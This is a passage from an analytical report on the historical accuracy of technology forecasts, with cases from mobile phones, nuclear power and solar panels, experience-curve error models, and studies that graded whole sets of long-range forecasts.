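Stated interest in a product is a poor guide to whether it will sell. From its own survey, AT&T (1991) estimated that more than half of American households would be interested in some kind of small wireless phone that worked almost anywhere, assuming such services were already widespread. People had also said encouraging things about the Picturephone, but only the mobile phone sold.

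### Where the 900,000 comes from

In the popular version of the story, AT&T asked the consultants McKinsey in 1980 how many Americans would subscribe to a mobile phone service by 2000, and McKinsey answered 900,000. American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025), whose text dates from about 2007, gives this version without citing a source.

The earliest of four accounts that give the number is from August 1993, when AT&T agreed to buy the mobile operator McCaw Cellular. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* attributes the forecast to "a consultant's study" from the early 1980s but doesn't name the consultant. A year or two later, the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia credited it to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. According to Covell's *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, AT&T itself filed the projection with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC),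 the American regulator, and Craig McCaw, the founder of McCaw Cellular, came across it in 1981.

The accounts agree on the number and the year, which suggests that they derive from a real document. They could all be true if a consultant wrote the study and AT&T used its result in the filing. But none of them quotes the study, and McKinsey's name appears only in the latest account. It is fairly certain that AT&T had a forecast of 900,000 by the early 1980s, but much less certain who wrote it.

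A forecast by Motorola, AT&T's main rival in mobile phones, is better documented. Electronic Business magazine printed it in a table in November 1980. Time's *Shocker* reports that the table predicted 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000. Time admits that the number could mean sales or subscribers. It also compares these ten markets with the whole country, which exaggerates the error. Still, Motorola's forecast shows that low expectations were not limited to AT&T, whoever made the 900,000 forecast.

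The actual number of users in 2000 was 109 million, according to an FCC count cited by Time. *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*, a Clinton White House paper written that year, also says the number had passed 100 million. AT&T's forecast therefore had a level error of about 0.008, meaning the outcome was 121 times the forecast.

### How a yearly error compounds

About 120,000 Americans had mobile phones in 1980, all of an older type used in cars. To reach 900,000 in twenty years, the number had to grow by 10.6 per cent a year, since (900,000 ÷ 120,000)^(1/20) = 1.106. To reach 109 million, it had to grow by 40.6 per cent a year. The table shows the results for rates between these two.

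| Growth per year, 1980–2000 | Subscribers in 2000 | Multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6% (forecast) | 0.9 million | 1 |
| 15.6% | 2.2 million | 2.4 |
| 20.6% | 5.1 million | 5.6 |
| 30.6% | 25 million | 28 |
| 40.6% (outcome) | 109 million | 121 |

An error of 30 percentage points a year in the growth rate is large, but even a 5-point error, which is easy to make with a new product, would have put a forecast off by a factor of 2.4 after twenty years.

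This makes it unfair to compare forecasts with different lead times by their level errors alone. We can instead take the ratio of outcome to forecast, raise it to the power of one over the lead time in years, and subtract one. The result is the percentage by which growth would have had to beat the forecast each year to produce the error. American Heritage gives three later forecasts of American subscribers to compare with AT&T's, and the trade paper RCR Wireless gives a fourth.

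| Forecast | For | Forecast (millions) | Outcome (millions) | Outcome ÷ forecast | Yearly shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, about 1980 | 2000 | 0.9 | 109 | 121 | 27% |
| Fortune, 1984 | end of 1989 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 26% |
| Donaldson, Lufkin, Jenrette, 1990 | 2000 | 56–67 | 109 | 1.6–1.9 | 5–7% |
| Industry projections, 1993 | end of 1997 | 36 | 57 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Herschel Shosteck Associates, 1994 | 2004 | 60–90 | 182 | 2.0–3.0 | 7–12% |

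(The 1993 projections covered cellular phones only, while the outcome includes all wireless customers, so the true error was a little smaller.)

By this measure, Fortune magazine did about as badly as AT&T. Fortune's forecast looks far better because it covered less than six years. If its error had grown at the same rate for twenty years, the outcome would have been about 95 times the forecast.

Every forecast in the table was too low, including those made after earlier ones had visibly failed. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) reports that in 1993 people in the industry joked about the early forecasts while publishing new ones that were too low by just as much. Jupiter, by contrast, cut its digital music forecasts until they were too low.

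AT&T's error can also be measured in years. RCR Wireless reports that the industry reached a million subscribers less than four years after the first commercial service opened in October 1983. The industry therefore reached AT&T's forecast for 2000 by 1987, about 13 years early.

### Why the forecasts were too low

The count of 120,000 was a bad starting point because it reflected the supply of radio channels, not demand. American Heritage reports that the country had 54 channels in 1980 and that New York's 12 channels served 700 customers. At least 25,000 people were on waiting lists, some for as long as ten years. The old system used one powerful transmitter to cover a city, so each call took up a channel across the whole city. Cellular systems divide the city into small areas, each with its own weak transmitter, and neighbouring areas use different frequencies. Areas further apart can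 use the same frequencies at the same time, which makes room for many more callers.

AT&T understood this better than anyone. Its engineers had outlined the idea in 1947, and it had been testing a cellular system near Chicago since 1978, so its forecast must have gone wrong mainly on how many people would want the service. One likely reason is that the forecasters assumed phones in 2000 would have the same weight, price and coverage as those of 1980. None of the four accounts describes the study's assumptions, so we can't confirm this. But American Heritage blames the whole run of low forecasts on a belief that ordinary people would neither need a mobile phone nor be able to afford one, which was a reasonable view of the phones available in 1980.

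All three soon changed. In 1964 a car phone weighed 40 pounds, and as late as 1985 a Canadian operator was selling a portable phone the size of a large lunch bucket for $2,500. By the mid-1990s, according to Sheth and Sisodia, the cheapest portable phones cost less than $100, and operators gave many away to people who signed a contract. The weight of a typical phone fell by more than half between 1992 and 1994. Service had reached all 734 licensed US markets by June 1992.

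Time attributes the fall in prices to economies of scale, meaning that unit costs drop as production grows, and to competition after AT&T's break-up. But competition was limited at first. The FCC allowed only two operators in each market, and Sheth and Sisodia cite a 1993 congressional investigation that found nearly identical prices in at least two-thirds of those markets. Average revenue per subscriber still fell from $197 a month in 1985 to about $70, partly because newer customers made fewer calls.

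AT&T made different mistakes with its two products. It assumed that people would want a Picturephone because it could build one that worked. With mobile phones, it had evidence of demand in the waiting lists, but it underestimated how much demand would grow as the phones improved. Invention & Technology notes that the Picturephone never had long waiting lists. People who wait years for an expensive, awkward product give better evidence of demand than people who say in a survey that they like the idea.

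The low forecast may have cost AT&T a great deal. The Los Angeles Times reports that it apparently persuaded executives to play down mobile phones, and at the break-up AT&T let its former regional companies take the business. In 1993 it agreed to pay $12.6 billion to return to the market. McCaw had seen the same forecast of 900,000 subscribers in 1981 and found it encouraging, according to Covell. The number was far too low, but even 900,000 subscribers was a big market for a small cable television company. McCaw began buying licences at about $4.50 for each person living in the area they covered, and by 1989 he was paying $350 a person.

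### Was the Picturephone just early?

AT&T tried again in 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, which sent colour pictures over an ordinary telephone line. NYU Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500* describes the phone as another failure and quotes Noll, who asked that year why a smaller and less clear picture should succeed now. AT&T had put off general residential use until the 1990s, but it did not come with this phone either.

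Video calling did eventually spread, through internet services such as Skype (launched in 2003) and Apple's FaceTime (2010). People used them on computers and smartphones they had bought for other reasons. This solved the network problem, because a caller no longer had to persuade friends to buy a special device.

Noll's claim that people had little need for video could still be partly right. If a picture adds only a few cents to the value of a call, nobody will pay $50 a month for it, but plenty of people will use it when it costs nothing extra. But that would mean cost mattered more in the 1970s than he allowed. Kraut and Fish were closer to being right, since families and friends did take up video for social calls.

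The historian Kenneth Lipartito saw the Picturephone as part of a longer effort. In *Picturephone and the information age* (2003), quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure*, he wrote that when a bold project fails, "others continue along the same road". On this view, AT&T got the timing wrong. If we count FaceTime as the start of general home use, AT&T's date of the 1990s was only ten to twenty years early.

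But AT&T was forecasting sales of its own sets on its own network, and those sales never came. Jupiter's forecast, by contrast, covered subscriptions from any company, so Spotify's customers count towards it. The Picturephone forecast failed, although the broader prediction that people would one day make video calls from home was right but early. Forecasters should get credit for the broader prediction only if they made it beforehand. Otherwise almost any failed product could be called early once something similar succeeded.

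## Energy prices: nuclear power and solar panels

AT&T probably underestimated mobile phones in part because it did not expect them to become so cheap. Electricity is better than phones for testing price forecasts, because a kilowatt-hour does the same work today as it did in the 1950s. Forecasters expected nuclear power to cost far less than it did, and solar panels to cost more than they did.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) dates the first commercial nuclear power plant to 1956 and the first practical use of solar cells, on a satellite, to 1958. American nuclear electricity then became two or three times as expensive, while the price of a solar panel fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. A 1950s forecast that neither price would change would have been too low by a factor of two or three for nuclear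 power and too high by a factor of more than 2,000 for solar panels.

### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted safe high-speed travel, much longer lives and an end to great famines. Terzic (2018) defends the industry in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* by pointing out that no commercial nuclear plant was in service when Strauss spoke.

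Strauss didn't say what would generate this electricity. All commercial nuclear plants use fission, which splits heavy atoms. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, argued in 1980 that Strauss had meant fusion, which joins light atoms, but couldn't say so because the government's fusion programme was still secret. The group relied on the opinions of a biographer, former commission staff and Strauss's son.

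The historian Thomas Wellock rejects this explanation in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that the speech was about fusion, and the staff's suggestions for it concerned fission reactors. A few days after the speech, reporters on a radio programme asked Strauss about the phrase and about power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He replied that his children and grandchildren would have such power and that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect. Strauss's answer on the radio is better evidence of what he meant than what his family and colleagues believed 25 years later.

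"Too cheap to meter" means that a company would still charge for electricity, but extra power would cost it so little that measuring each customer's use was not worth the trouble. Strauss compared electricity to water, which many households then paid for without a meter. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a power company, called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel were a fifth of the bill, even free fuel would leave the customer paying the other four-fifths for power stations and wires. People who were children in 1954 are now over seventy, and their electricity is still metered.

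Strauss's prediction was his own, not an official forecast, and he told his audience so. He also said that a serious government body should not make predictions. The trade magazine Electrical World called the idea a "delusion". Makhijani, a critic of nuclear power, reports that several government and corporate studies had concluded the opposite by 1954. He quotes General Electric's research director, who said in 1951 that nuclear power would be "expensive power, not cheap power". Wellock and Makhijani disagree about how innocent the phrase was, but both show that many experts at the time did not believe it.

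Later cost forecasts are stronger evidence against the experts. Farmer and Lafond, citing a 2009 study by Cooper, report that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, a level error of about 0.33. These forecasters had years of rising costs to learn from, so their errors are harder to attribute to bad luck than a single bad forecast would be. Farmer and Lafond suggest that experts can make the same mistake because they share the same information, copy each other or have a financial interest in the answer.

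The rise in nuclear costs is hard to state as one number. Farmer and Lafond's factor of two or three describes the general trend, by the year each plant opened, in what it cost American plants to generate electricity. Most of that cost is construction. The nuclear series in their dataset covers 20 years and rises by an average of about 14 per cent a year, so it ends about twelve times as high as it began. That average depends only on the first and last years, and individual plants varied a great deal. Part of the extra money paid for safer plants, so the later ones were not quite the same product.

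### What the IEA projected for solar power

The best-known failures in forecasting solar power were forecasts of adoption, not price. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projects how much solar capacity the world will install in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The table gives projections from three periods, with capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts.

| Outlook | Projected yearly additions | Actual yearly additions |
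|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
| 2015 | below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | 50 GW in 2015, about 135 GW in 2020 |
| 2018 | declining to 90 GW by 2035 | about 135 GW in 2020 |

The first row comes from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace. The second comes from an Energy Watch Group analysis reported in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, and the third from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). These outlets favour solar power, but the IEA made the projections.

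The 2010 outlook was too low by a factor of ten after only five years. That is a yearly shortfall of 58 per cent, more than twice that of AT&T's mobile-phone forecast.

The IEA repeated the same mistake each year. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, it raised its starting point to match the latest sales but still assumed that yearly additions would stay about the same. If additions grow by 30 per cent a year, a flat projection is too low by a factor of 3.7 after five years and 13.8 after ten.

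The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its head, Fatih Birol, says so in PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*, and Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* reports the same position. The agency's main scenario describes where existing and announced policies would lead. If governments then adopt stronger policies and solar power grows faster, that doesn't refute the scenario, because it only describes what would happen without those stronger policies.

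This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the main scenario as the IEA's best guess, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. The outlooks also contain scenarios with much stronger climate policies, and pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive of these vastly underestimated solar growth. The IEA also publishes five-year projections that it does call forecasts, and PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) says its solar market forecasts have been far too low as well. Weak policy assumptions can't be the only cause if the agency's numbers were also too low in its strong-policy scenarios and its ordinary forecasts.

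Companies that sell forecasts made similar errors, though they had no reason to assume that policy would stay the same. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, a level the industry passed in 2020. BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 GW for 2021 and later raised this to 160 to 209 GW.

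Extending the growth curve would not have given an accurate forecast either. Farmer and Lafond did this in an appendix and found that solar power could supply 20 per cent of energy consumption by 2027. With a year to go, it supplies far less. Their projection assumed that growth in yearly additions would not slow, whereas the IEA assumed that it would stop at once. They gave no error range for the projection, though they had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth.

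### The experience curve

Forecasts of the price of solar panels often use the experience curve, or Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. It relates the cost of one unit to the total number of units ever made:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here a is the cost when cumulative production equals one unit, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. When production doubles from X to 2X, the cost changes from a × X^(−b) to a × (2X)^(−b), which is 2^(−b) times as much. The fraction is the same for every doubling, however large X already is. The learning rate is the percentage saved at each doubling:

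learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Suppose panels cost $5 a watt when the world has made 1 GW of them, and b is 0.322. Then 2^(−0.322) = 0.80, so the learning rate is 20 per cent. The panels cost $4 a watt at 2 GW, $3.20 at 4 GW and $2.56 at 8 GW. After ten doublings, at 1,024 GW, they cost $5 × 0.8^10 = $0.54 a watt. The first doubling takes 1 GW of new production and the tenth takes 512 GW, so the price falls steadily over time only if factories make more panels each year.

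Our World in Data's *Learning curves* uses solar panels as its main example of a technology that follows Wright's law. The law's formula contains no dates, so a forecaster who wants to predict the price in a given year must also predict production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) puts the doubling time of solar production at roughly three years. If the price falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, that works out to about 7 per cent a year. If each doubling took six years, the price would fall by less than 4 per cent a year.

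A price forecast therefore depends on an adoption forecast, but a large error in adoption produces a much smaller error in price. Suppose the world has installed 100 GW in total and is adding 20 GW a year. If additions stay flat, as the IEA tended to assume, the total after ten years is 300 GW and the price falls by 30 per cent. If additions grow by 30 per cent a year, the total is about 1,200 GW and the price falls by 55 per cent. In that case, the flat projection underestimates additions in the tenth year by a factor of about 14 but overestimates the price by a factor of only 1.6.

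A simpler rule assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production. Researchers call it Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. If production grows at a constant rate, it and Wright's law give the same forecast, because production then doubles at regular intervals. But if Wright's law describes a cause, subsidies that speed up production will also make panels cheaper sooner, whereas under Moore's law they won't affect the price.

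### How well the rules predict costs

Nagy and colleagues tested six such rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. They used every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data. For each technology, they pretended to be in some past year, fitted each rule to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This method, known as hindcasting, prevents a rule from looking good just because it was fitted to the data it is tested on.

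Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the final comparison. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining five rules. The choice of rule therefore matters less than whether the technology is unusually erratic.

The results of Nagy and colleagues imply that cost forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 2.8 after twenty. They measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and forecast cost, and found that the square root of the error's size began at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 for each year of lead time. After ten years the square root was therefore about 0.42, which makes the error about 0.18. Their chart of errors uses base-10 logarithms, so this is a factor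 of 10^0.18, or about 1.5.

They could not establish which law describes the cause of falling costs, because production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that when one law forecasts too high a cost, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

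### Why the error grows with lead time

Farmer and Lafond worked out how much error to expect in a cost forecast before the outcome is known. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, its trend, plus a random shock. Shocks persist, so a year of unexpectedly high costs raises expected costs in every later year too. The forecaster estimates the trend from past data and extends it.

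This forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks accumulate, and their contribution to the squared error grows in proportion to the lead time. The estimated trend will also be slightly wrong, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, so its contribution grows with the square of the lead time. Together they give

mean squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the lead time in years, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K the typical size of a yearly shock. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for the fact that the forecaster has to estimate K as well.

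Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.15 for solar panels. The table shows the factor by which a forecast would typically be too high or too low, calculated from their formula with that value.

| Lead time | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 8.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

More data barely improves a forecast for next year, but it matters a great deal for a forecast twenty years ahead.

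Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five past changes and with lead times of up to 20 years. The errors grew with lead time at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to come in runs, so a bad year is more likely to be followed by another. They added a parameter for these runs and chose its value to match the observed errors, so the match in overall size is expected. But a single value fitted nearly all twenty lead times, which was not guaranteed and is better evidence for the model.

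At long lead times, costs fell slightly less than forecast. The difference was not statistically significant for lead times of up to 11 years, and fewer technologies had enough data to test longer ones.

The model gives a full range of outcomes, so a forecaster can state a probability. Solar panels cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year. Extending that trend to 2030 gives a middle forecast of about $0.15. With the allowance for runs of shocks, a typical error over 17 years is a factor of 2.8, so the price could easily be anywhere from $0.05 to $0.42. Farmer and Lafond gave about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

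### Experts against models

A forecaster can ask experts instead of extending a trend. In a formal expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists what a technology will cost in a given year and how sure they are. The specialists usually answer with a range that should contain the true cost 90 per cent of the time. They may know about a new material or factory that hasn't yet affected prices.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Verdolini and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts, made between 2007 and 2016, with those of four models that forecast cost from time or cumulative capacity. They checked forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, by CMCC, one of the institutes involved, the models' 90 per cent ranges were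 much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost. The models' middle forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

Both methods were too pessimistic, with middle forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector. One wave of policy could have affected several of the technologies at once, so the test provides less evidence than six independent cases would. No forecast was made more than ten years ahead. The researchers warn against concluding that models are generally better than experts.

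Experts have been overconfident in other technology forecasts too. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts find many of them inaccurate, and that the true value falls outside the stated range too often. Meng and colleagues also compared forecasts for 2030 and found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did. The experts' ranges for 2019 had missed more often than the models' ranges, so the experts had little reason to give narrower ranges for 2030.

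Fear of embarrassment may explain some of the caution about solar power. Gambhir, a researcher interviewed in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, said that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 per cent fall in cost within ten years. The same fall sounds much less absurd when expressed as 15 per cent a year. Once costs have fallen, experts do revise their forecasts to follow the trend, as a model does automatically. Wind-power specialists surveyed for a second time expected lower costs than before, and *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* attributes this partly to the cost reductions of the previous five years.

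But the fear of sounding too optimistic can't explain the forecasts of nuclear costs, which were too low for decades. A model that extends past trends would have done better for nuclear power too, provided it allowed costs to rise. Farmer and Lafond observed that, given the history of nuclear costs, even a forecast of constant costs looked optimistic.

### Where the method breaks down

The good results above come mostly from technologies whose costs fell. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 because the data did not show a statistically significant improvement. Nuclear electricity was one of the 13, along with crude oil, petrol, refined sugar and gas pipelines. They chose these using each technology's full history, which no forecaster would have had at the time. The results hardly changed when they repeated the test on random halves of the remaining 53, but this can't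 show how the method would have performed on the 13 they excluded.

Commodity prices can limit how far the cost of energy falls. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes technologies, which people learn to make more cheaply, from commodities such as coal. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, according to Farmer and Lafond. Fuel makes up about 40 per cent of the cost of electricity from coal, so cheaper power stations can reduce the total only so far. Solar panels contain commodities too, and their price rose slightly in early 2021 when polysilicon, their main raw material, became scarce.

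A second problem is that forecasters have only short data series when a forecast would be most useful. With five past changes, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 8 after twenty years, even for a technology no more erratic than solar panels, and the real errors were larger. Forecasts that extend trends in the price of AI services or in AI test scores rely on similarly short histories. Even a good estimate of the learning rate can leave cost forecasts uncertain. *The structure of technological learning* finds that for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, the same learning rate gives very different cost forecasts depending on whether experience with one design, or in one region, is assumed to lower costs for other designs or regions.

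The method also seems more accurate than it is if people choose their examples after the technology has succeeded. Nagy and colleagues needed ten years of production data, so they could not have included a product like the Picturephone, which AT&T sold for about four years. Solar power is now the standard example of the experience curve because its price fell so far. In 1958 nobody had a series of prices for either solar panels or nuclear power, and a forecaster who assumed a learning rate of 20 per cent for both would have been badly wrong about nuclear power.

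A better approach would use features that people can observe at the start to predict which technologies will get cheaper. One candidate is modularity, the degree to which a technology consists of small identical units. A factory makes millions of solar panels and can improve the next batch, while a company building a nuclear plant may wait years before it builds another. In a 2024 study, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate designs by complexity and by how much each installation needed to be customized, then converted these ratings into learning rates. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat. All three are also among the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's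 data, so a harder test would include technologies like nuclear power and use ratings collected before anyone knew how costs had changed.

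## What studies find when they grade whole sets of forecasts

This report chose the cases of paid music, telephones and energy, and other cases could give a different impression of how often forecasts fail. Several researchers have avoided this problem by grading every forecast they could check in a whole set. Their hit rates (the share of graded forecasts counted as right) range from 3 to 100 per cent. Forecasters differ in skill, but much of this range comes from differences in the graders' rules.

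*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), an early study, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to it, and this was a lenient test because it set no deadline. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped little if at all, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference.

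### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight judges from industry and universities grade all 100 forecasts.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how judges graded each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 one that might still come true, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one that seemed absurd. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed. Under this rule, a forecast can fail even if most of the judges thought it had come true. For example,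 a forecast with five grades of 2 and three of 3 would average 2.4 and fail.

The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while every other field scored below about 50 per cent. He thinks computing was easier to forecast because people could already see in 1967 that the equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper.

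Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, adds another possible reason. Someone who projected past progress forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated later progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Optimistic forecasts are more likely to come true on time in a field where progress speeds up.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to arrive, though it could be read in other ways. He points to their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range includes odds as high as five to one, or a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list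 were more likely than that.

Giving each innovation a 90 per cent chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50 per cent chance. We don't know how hard the list was to predict, though, because nobody asked other well-informed people in 1967 what they expected of the same 100 innovations.

### Method and lead time

In 2011 and 2012 the Tauri Group, an analytics firm, graded technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Its first study covered 310 forecasts. For the second, Carie Mullins and her team found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to grade but could establish what had happened for only 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The firm counted a forecast as right if the predicted year was off by no more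 than 30 per cent of the lead time, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

Members of the team published their results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Of nine attributes they examined, only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that forecasts with lead times of up to ten years were right 38 to 39 per cent of the time, but longer ones only 14 per cent.

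Forecasts that extended numerical trends did better than those that relied on opinion. However, the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Experts' errors tended to be about timing, which quantitative methods predicted better.

Open Philanthropy then paid for *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which graded only long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser chose serious documents containing forecasts with lead times of at least ten years, including *The Year 2000* and reports by the United Nations and NASA. The documents covered population, economics and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins's team took 761 gradable forecasts from 16 documents, established the outcome of 435 and excluded 12 with extreme errors. Of the remaining 423, 36 per cent were right. The table gives the results for the five most common methods.

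| Method | Right | Graded | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 | 78 | 49% |
| Describing trends in words | 15 | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 41 | 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 58 | 17% |

Mullins estimates that random guesses would have been right 21 per cent of the time and concludes that every method beat guessing, but expert opinion was right less often than that. She tested whether each method was clearly worse than guessing. With only 58 forecasts, expert opinion was not clearly worse, but that does not show it was better. The 21 per cent estimate is also doubtful because it depends on assumptions about which years a guesser would choose, and Muehlhauser does not find it convincing.

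Mullins also concludes that extending trends works better than asking experts. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single document, a 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer for the research organization RAND, so the comparison may reflect that report more than experts in general. The result for numerical trends also depends heavily on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which was right 19 times out of 28. The other two documents using this method were right 19 times out of 50, or 38 per cent, the same rate as forecasts made with models.

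Unlike the earlier study, Mullins's study found no decline in accuracy with lead time. Forecasts were right 34 per cent of the time at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 37 per cent beyond that. This is partly because the grading rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast but nine years in a thirty-year one, so the hit rate would stay the same even if errors grew in proportion to lead time. Mullins also checked the errors in years and found that they did not trend upward with lead time, but she could do this only for events that had happened.

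The same limitation affects her conclusion that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. She had dates for only 236 of the 423 forecasts. The other 187 counted as failures, but this comparison leaves them out because their error couldn't be measured in years. Many of them presumably predicted things that have still not happened. If so, the full set tends to be too early. The dated forecasts alone can be misleading. In those based on expert opinion, events came six years earlier than predicted on average, which makes the experts look cautious, but only 19 of the 58 events they predicted had happened.

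### How the grading rule changes the verdict

Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, even if the forecast was of a level in a given year. Open Philanthropy's notes on the study give several examples. In 1978 a forecaster predicted that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The actual share was 58.5 per cent, so the prediction was 94 per cent of the actual figure, which most people would call a good forecast. But the share had reached 55 per cent in 1985, and Mullins's team marked the forecast wrong because it was five years off and the 30 per cent rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years.

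A 1975 forecast did even worse. It said that in 1985 three ground stations for deep-space communication would each have two 64-metre antennas and one 26-metre antenna. The graders found that the stations already had these antennas in 1972, so they marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years. A grader who read it as a description of 1985 would have checked only which antennas the stations had that year.

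Vague wording gives graders even more freedom. Gordon and Helmer predicted in 1964 that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. Doctors had already been using vaccines against particular diseases for decades, but the forecast was false if it meant one vaccine against everything. Gordon and Helmer also predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that the internet could make that true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

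Such problems are common. Mullins's team needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation to check 41 per cent of the forecasts they graded. In the earlier Tauri Group data, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but were right about as often.

### Military technology in 2020

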